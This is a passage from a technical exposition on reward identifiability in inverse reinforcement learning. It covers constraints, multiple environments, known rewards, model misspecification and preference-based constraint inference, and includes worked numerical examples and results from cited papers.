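An observer who knows the transition law and the costs can check this condition before seeing any behaviour. A constant feature violates it because a constant is a shaping term. A feature that equals one of the costs also violates it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it includes every cost, even those whose constraints have slack.

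In the robot's town, if the observer knows that only the delivery carries a reward, the equation from the robot's choice at the depot reduces to $0.09\,r_C=0.9$, so the delivery is worth 10. With a limit on the use of Market Street, the condition fails for any feature, because shaping accounts for six of the reward's seven degrees of freedom and the cost accounts for the seventh. If the limit is active, the observer gets only a lower bound on $r_C$.

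Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the rank condition on a 6 by 6 grid with four moves. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The expert earns 0.5 in each of two cells and nothing elsewhere, and may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular regions. They used two sets of candidate rewards, one with a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, which satisfies the condition, and one with a feature for each of the 36 cells, which does not.

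The observer received the expert's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. The table gives the loss, in reward plus entropy, of an agent trained on the recovered reward:

| Does the observer model the limits? | Features | Loss under the old limits | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | $5.3\times10^{-15}$ | $9.2\times10^{-14}$ |
| Yes | 36 | $2.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0017 |
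| No | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the observer has recovered the true reward, and the remaining loss is rounding error.

In the second row, the reward fits the old behaviour but isn't quite right. With a feature for every cell, the observer can express the cost of each region exactly, and so cannot tell how rewarding the cells inside the regions are. The loss is only 0.0017, but the theory doesn't guarantee a small loss. The recovered reward plus a large multiple of the costs would fit the old behaviour equally well, and would send the agent into the regions as soon as the limits were lifted.

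The observer in the third row can use only rewards on the edge of the grid to explain why the expert avoids the regions. No such reward explains this well, so there is a loss even under the old limits.

The observer in the fourth row can put a penalty on the regions. This reproduces the old behaviour well, but the penalty remains after the limits are lifted. A reward's fit under the old limits is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Of the two observers who ignored the limits, the one whose reward fitted ten times better under them had twice the loss once they were lifted.

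In a second experiment, the observer saw only sampled trajectories and used all 36 features. Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values gave rewards much closer to the true one than limiting the sum of their squares. The first limit favours rewards with many zeros, and the true reward was zero in all but two cells. Assuming that most cells have zero reward also adds information about the reward, and it helps only if the assumption is correct.

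### Several environments

Observers can do without such assumptions if they see agents with the same reward in different environments. Suppose two entropy-regularised agents have transition laws or discount factors that differ. Each policy gives the reward up to a shaping term for its own environment, so

$$\beta\log\pi_1+U_1v_1=\beta\log\pi_2+U_2v_2 .$$

This is a set of linear equations in the two unknown value functions. Cao and colleagues prove that they determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments have no shaping terms in common except constants. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that is easy to compute. With $n$ states, two experts are enough if and only if

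$$\operatorname{rank}\,[U_1\;\;U_2]=2n-1 .$$

The rank can't be higher, because both environments share the constants. They generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and all the pairs passed the test. This is expected from the determinant argument above, since almost any small change to a failing pair produces one that passes.

Two robots in the same town with different discount factors illustrate the method. If parking is worth nothing, a robot with discount factor $\gamma$ and $\beta=1$ reveals the value of

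$$r_M-r_1-\gamma\,r_2+(\gamma-\gamma^2)\,r_C=\frac1\gamma\log\frac{\pi(\text{Market Street})}{\pi(\text{River Road})}.$$

The robot with $\gamma=0.9$ takes Market Street on 69% of its trips, which makes the right-hand side 0.9. The robot with $\gamma=0.5$ takes it on 78%, which makes the right-hand side 2.5. If the observer knows that $r_2=0$, subtracting the equations leaves $0.16\,r_C=1.6$, so the delivery is worth 10 and $r_M$ equals $r_1$. With a third discount factor, the observer would not need to know $r_2$. But $r_M$ and $r_1$ appear only as a difference, so the observer cannot find their individual values with any number of discount factors.

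The robot chooses only once, which gives the observer too few equations. In general, Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough if the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. The exact condition is that constant functions of the state are the only ones whose expected next value never depends on the action. Under the same condition, an observer can recover a reward from a single agent if that reward depends only on the state.

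This approach fails in some environments, however many experts there are. If one part of the state, such as the weather, depends only on its own past, the agent can't influence it. A bonus for every sunny day would then leave behaviour unchanged in every environment, so the observer could never detect it.

A shared cost limit has a similar effect. This section's results on several environments assume unconstrained agents, but the formula for compatible rewards can also be applied to constrained ones. If every expert is at an active limit on the same cost, adding any positive multiple of that cost to the reward changes none of their policies, so more environments of this kind cannot remove the ambiguity. Adding one expert whose cost is below its limit can remove it, if the pair of environments passes the rank test and the cost is not a sum of shaping terms from the two.

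### A reward the observer already knows

Economists who study choices over time, such as when a firm leaves a market, often fix the reward of one action in advance. Let $a_0$ be an action whose reward $g(s)$ the observer knows in every state. The formula for the reward of an entropy-regularised agent then contains only one unknown, the value function $v$. Solving for it gives

$$v=(I-\gamma P_{a_0})^{-1}\bigl(g-\beta\log\pi(a_0\mid\cdot)\bigr).$$

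The inverse always exists because $\gamma<1$. Once the observer has $v$, the same formula gives the reward of every other action, with no free constant. econirl lists a method that uses economic "anchors" to recover rewards that depend on the action.

The known reward must be the agent's actual reward, not just a value chosen by convention. Suppose that a firm has a 10% probability of leaving a market for good each month, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If leaving brings nothing, then $v=-\ln0.1\approx2.30$, and the reward for a month in the market is $\ln0.9+0.1\times2.30\approx0.12$. If the firm can instead sell its equipment for 5 when it leaves, the same 10% probability gives $v\approx7.30$ and a monthly reward of about 0.62.

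Both accounts explain the 10% equally well, but they make different predictions. Suppose a new rule closes half of the remaining firms at random each month, with no chance to sell. The first account predicts that firms will leave with a probability of 36% a month, and the second predicts 89%.

Knowing one action's reward doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by an active limit, unless it also determines the shadow price. In the capped example, an observer who knows that the first action is worth 0 still learns only that the second is worth at least 1.10.

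A deadline can supply similar information. Cao and colleagues consider an agent with a fixed number of steps, the same reward function at each step and a final reward that the observer knows. At the last step, the agent weighs only its immediate reward and the known final one, so the observer can work out the reward up to one unknown number per state. Earlier choices can determine these numbers up to a constant. $d+1$ steps are enough if moves are deterministic, the agent can stay at its starting state, and every state is within $d$ moves of that state. The observer needs many runs because the policy is different at each step.

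### Does the reward have to be exact?

An observer who needs the reward only for a particular new environment does not have to recover it up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward recovered from two observed environments transfers to a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. Equivalently, every change to the reward that is a shaping term in both observed environments must also be one in the third.

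An undetectable bonus for sunny days does no harm as long as the agent still can't control the weather. In a simulated grid with a randomly changing wind, the reward was never identifiable, but experts under four different wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed for full identification, but the recovered reward still led to the right policy in a third, far more volatile market. When the researchers restricted the reward to three known features (output, remaining capital and investment), they recovered it exactly.

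With limited data, however, the rank test is too weak. In the two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper, the agent earns 1 per step in state B and nothing in state A. In the first environment, the next state is A with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, it is A with probability 0.25, except that one action taken in A makes A slightly more likely. The two environments pass the rank test however small this effect is, but the reversed reward fits almost as well as the true one, so an observer with finite data could still infer the reversed reward.

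Now put an agent with the reversed reward into a third environment, where it can stay in A or move to B for good. It stays in A 96% of the time. Starting in either state with equal probability, it loses 4.81 out of a possible discounted total of 16.2, counting entropy. (The paper prints a slightly different transition law, for which the loss would be about 1.1, but the 4.81 it reports is correct for this one.)

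The paper therefore replaces exact transfer with *ε-transferability*, which requires only that a policy optimal for the recovered reward be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal under the true reward. Instead of a pass-or-fail test, it uses the angles between the two environments' spaces of shaping terms. If these spaces are nearly parallel, a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the recovered reward. The paper proves that learning from two experts in sufficiently different environments guarantees approximate transfer to any transition law, and that a single expert can be enough when the law changes only slightly.

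Data from the two robots give a much less precise estimate of the delivery's value when their environments differ only slightly. The true value is 10. With 10,000 trips each and $r_2=0$, the standard error is about 0.3 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but about 4.4 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

An observer who can choose the environments should therefore choose ones whose differences help identify the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a method for entropy-regularised experts whose reward is linear in known features. It first goes through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that the data so far determine least.

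They prove that, after this first phase, the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In environments outside the set, a further error can remain because some parts of the reward aren't revealed by any available environment.

In one test, the observer could choose among 100 random mazes. When it chose actively from the start, without the first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it reached with 100 when taking the mazes in turn. The method often chose mazes that were impossible to solve. If the expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, the observer learns that all the places the expert can reach are equally rewarding.

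In another test, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten random environments, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones:

| Method | Worst loss in new environments |
|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively from the start | 0.126 |
| IRL, active choice after a first phase | 0.136 |
| IRL, environments taken in turn | 0.196 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 0.200 |
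| IRL in one environment | 0.244 |

The proof requires the first phase, but skipping it gave the best result, so the guarantee is probably too cautious. The last two rows show that, with demonstrations from only one environment, the recovered reward did worse in new environments than a copy of the expert's policy. This is evidence against the usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy.

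## What follows if the model of the agent is wrong

Extra environments and known rewards help an observer only if the observer also knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. In the results so far, the agent followed optimal choice, softmax choice or gradient learning, sometimes under a cost limit. People follow none of these rules exactly, and an observer can also misjudge a machine, for instance by assuming the wrong discount factor.

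### Splitting behaviour into a rule and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming a rule. Let a *decision rule* $\mathcal D$ be a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair $(\mathcal D,r)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $\mathcal D(r)=\pi$. Their argument has four premises:

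1. The decision rule can be any function from rewards to policies, however foolish.
2. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, but knows nothing else about the rule or the reward.
3. The observer prefers simple explanations, where the simplicity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
4. A pair that people would accept as a sensible account of someone's wishes and biases needs a longer program than the policy alone.

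The first two premises already imply that every reward fits the observed policy $\pi$. For any reward, the observer can choose the rule that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$. A constraint that permits only $\pi$ has the same effect.

One might expect the third premise to remove such contrived rules, but it does not. For a delivery robot that always takes River Road, three contrived pairs are:

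| Decision rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Take River Road, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the robot takes, 0 for the others |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the robot takes, 0 for the others |

Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program. Any pair that explains the policy also generates it, because a program only has to apply the rule to the reward. A few further instructions turn the policy into one of the contrived pairs. Up to a small constant, therefore,

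$$K(\text{contrived pair})\;\le\;K(\pi)\;\le\;K(\mathcal D,r)$$

for every pair that explains the policy, including the true one.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. A robot that maximises a reward penalising Market Street behaves identically to one that minimises the negative of that reward. For a softmax agent, switching between the two means changing the sign of both the reward and $\beta$, which leaves the policy unchanged because it depends only on their ratio. A program that minimises need be no longer than one that maximises, though even a small difference in length could matter under a common simplicity prior, which halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program.

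These results depend on a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. The fourth premise is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of a person would have to include the size of every such bias, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The premise is less plausible for a robot with a short reward function and a standard planning algorithm, because the true pair may be the shortest description of the robot's policy. Even then, the reversed pair would be about as short.

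Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy someone adopts on the agent's behalf has, under some reward, at least half the worst possible loss. Observing the agent in more environments may not help, because the observer can reverse both the rule and the reward in all of them.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

The usual reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann agree with, is to reject the first premise and restrict the rule. They point out that people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often reach the same conclusions, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions".

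The observer can rule out some of the contrived pairs by making the weak assumption that the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the rules that ignore or minimise the reward. It does not exclude the robot that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, since that robot's behaviour is optimal for its reward. To exclude it, the observer must also restrict the reward, for example by letting it depend only on a few features of the places the robot visits.

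Another reply is to learn the agent's rule from tasks in which the observer knows the reward, then apply it where the reward is unknown. This assumes that the agent uses the same rule in both kinds of task. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the rule and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

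An observer can also ask people what they want, or ask them to compare outcomes. Formally, the answers are still behaviour, and someone who always named the worse outcome would reverse every inference. But the observer can now assume that people answer honestly rather than that they act well, which is often easier to defend.

### Which wrong models are harmless

In practice, observers choose a rule they know is only approximately right. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors matter. Their observer assumes one rule while the agent follows another, and finds a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed rule. The error is harmless if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

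The paper covers three assumed rules. The *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses its current action by softmax but plans as if it would act optimally from the next step on.

| Assumed rule | Harmless errors, same optimal policies | Harmless errors, same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any rule that gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong $\beta$ |
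| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong $\beta$ |

An optimal policy that breaks ties evenly shows exactly which actions are best in each state. If the agent's real rule produces the optimal policy for some other reward, the observer will infer the wrong best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more error because its policies also depend on the sizes of the differences in value. The agent that picks the better of two actions 90% of the time meets the condition in the table, but the one whose strong habit outweighed its preference does not.

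Skalse and Abate leave constrained agents to future work. The nearest case in the literature is an observer who is wrong about which options the agent had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Freedman, Shah and Dragan's study of such errors, which can be catastrophic.

The condition in the table also shows when an observer can overlook a cap and still rank the actions correctly. In the capped-action example, an observer who overlooks the cap of $3/4$ infers a gap of 1.10 instead of 2, which still has the right sign. With a cap of 0.4, the policy becomes $(0.6,0.4)$ and the observer infers a gap of $-0.41$, which has the wrong sign. For two actions, the inferred ranking is correct as long as the cap is above one half.

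With three actions, the observer can identify the best action and still rank other policies wrongly. For the agent with rewards 0, 1 and 4 and a cap of $3/4$ on the third action, an observer who overlooks the cap infers rewards of 0, 1 and 2.41. Taking the third action 30% of the time and the first otherwise has a true expected reward of 1.2, compared with 1 for always taking the second action. Under the inferred rewards, the mixed policy's expected reward is only 0.72, so the observer wrongly ranks it below always taking the second action.

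### Small errors with large effects

Errors in the discount factor can do more damage. Suppose the delivery robot, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, takes Market Street on 69% of its trips, but the observer believes that $\gamma=0.89$. From the odds, the observer correctly infers that turning into Market Street is worth 0.81 more than turning into River Road. A reward of 0.81 for making the turn would explain this. So would a reward of 178.81 for the turn and $-200$ on the street itself, because

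$$178.81-0.89\times200=0.81 .$$

With the true discount factor, this second reward makes Market Street worth 1.19 less than River Road, so a robot with that reward would take Market Street on only 23% of its trips.

Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can be far from the true one however close the assumed discount factor is to the agent's own, unless the two are equal, as long as the agent's actions affect which state it moves to. They measure the error on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, the largest possible error. The worst-case error is at least 0.5, at which the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

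The same bound holds for errors in the transition law. Their example is a grid where moves are slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward is 1 for each of these moves, and another is $-1$ for the straight move and 2 for the diagonal ones. Both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, and both have the opposite sign for moves to the left. If moves stop being slippery, the second reward is $-1$ for going right and 1 for going left, while the first is still higher for going right.

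This example relies on redistribution, so it needs a reward that depends on the next state. Skalse and Abate note that the theorem about the transition law may not apply if the reward depends only on state and action, as it does in most of the constrained theory. Even then, shaping depends on the transition law, so the observer can still be wrong.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preference. With $\beta=1$, reward gaps of 0.02 and $-0.02$ lead an agent to take the second action 50.5% and 49.5% of the time. Requiring a minimum reward size does not prevent this, because the observer can add a large shaping term to either reward. However, an agent that is almost indifferent loses little when someone mistakes its preference.

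These are worst cases. In the discount example, the misleading reward contains values about 200 times as large as the difference it has to explain, and an observer who knew the plausible size of the rewards could rule it out. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions on the reward can help if the true reward satisfies them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, while better models reduced those errors.

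### Two agents with the same conduct

An overlooked constraint can hide a conflict of interest. Suppose a company has two buyers and wants each to place 10% of its orders with a backup supplier. Both buyers are softmax agents with $\beta=1$. The willing buyer shares the company's aims, and its reward is 2.20 lower for the backup supplier than for the main one, so it places 10% of its orders there. The reluctant buyer's reward is 3 higher for the backup supplier, but the company caps those orders at 10%, so it also places 10% there.

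An observer who overlooks the cap computes $\ln(0.1/0.9)=-2.20$ for both buyers and concludes that both share the company's aims. This figure is the reward gap minus the shadow price of the cap, which for the reluctant buyer is $3-5.20=-2.20$. An observer who includes the cap concludes only that each buyer's gap is at least $-2.20$, which is true of both but doesn't distinguish them.

A change in conditions can separate them:

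| Change | Willing buyer's share of orders to the backup | Reluctant buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Cap tightened to 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Cap loosened to 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Cap removed | 10% | 95% |
| Backup supplier becomes less attractive by 1 | 4% | 10% |

The test in the last row is useful because the company can run it without loosening the cap. The willing buyer reduces its orders, while the reluctant buyer's reward still drives it to the limit. A few hundred orders would be enough to distinguish 4% from 10%.

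This test would fail if a fixed penalty of 5.20, rather than a cap, restrained the reluctant buyer. Both buyers would then drop to 4%, and they would behave differently only once the company changed the penalty. Even removing the limit works only if the buyer believes it is gone. A buyer who expects to be punished later for using its freedom is still constrained, and the observer has again left that constraint out.

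If the buyers learn by gradient ascent, an observer can also tell them apart by watching them train. The reluctant buyer's log-odds would rise about four times as fast as the willing buyer's if both started at 2% of orders with the same learning rate and the cap had no effect until they reached it.

### Wrong dynamics and comparison data

Observers who infer the constraint itself also depend on a model of the environment. An expert driver may keep one metre from the edge of a dry road, but a car that follows the same rule on ice may slide off. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that such differences between training and use can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method trains the agent against an opponent whose interference represents the error in the dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until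 the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. The paper reports that this works in discrete and continuous environments.

Comparisons can supply information about a constraint without expert demonstrations. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, assume a known reward and an unknown cost and threshold. People see two trajectories, choose the safer one, and label each as safe or unsafe. The usual model of human comparisons, known as Bradley–Terry, then applies to total costs instead of rewards:

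$$\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1))}} .$$

Whether an agent meets a limit on expected cost depends on the size of the costs as well as their order. If nine trips cost 0 and one costs 50, the average is 5. A model that gives the bad trip a cost of 10 ranks the trips correctly but puts the average at 1. Li and colleagues argue that real costs often have such rare, very high values, because one accident leads to others, and that the standard model underestimates them.

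The proposed remedy is a "dead zone". With the safety threshold set to zero, training pushes the cost of unsafe trajectories above a positive margin, rather than just above zero. A further term favours cost estimates that are more spread out. The model first learns from stored comparisons, then from small batches of new ones as the agent trains. In this second stage, the method adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share.

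They tested it on six simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each. The table gives average return and true cost for the three navigation tasks:

| Task and cost limit | Trained with the true cost | Standard comparison model | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | return 23.5, cost 20.7 | return 24.3, cost 27.0 | return 23.4, cost 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | return 4.8, cost 36.2 | return 4.1, cost 41.9 | return 3.2, cost 34.9 |
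| Button, 40 | return 9.0, cost 38.3 | return 9.0, cost 50.8 | return 8.7, cost 37.5 |

The new method kept average cost within the limit on all six tasks, but in Push its return was a third lower than with the true cost. The standard model did not fail on every task. In a walking task with a limit of 5, its average cost was 4.9 and its return was higher than the new method's. Without the later batches of comparisons, the new method exceeded the limit in both tasks where the paper tested this, with costs of 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push.

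Li and colleagues assume that people answer without error. Error-free comparisons show only the order of the costs, and the safety labels show only which side of the threshold each trajectory falls on. The size of the costs therefore depends partly on the margin, which is an assumption about the cost function. A margin of 1 matched the true costs better than 0 or 2 in the Goal and Push tasks, but an observer who doesn't know the true costs couldn't check this.

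In the example of the two buyers, an observer could learn from such labels that the company counts sending more than 10% of orders to the backup supplier as a violation. The observer would then know to include the cap and would stop treating $-2.20$ as the exact gap. But the labels describe the company's limit, so they would not reveal which buyer wants to exceed it.
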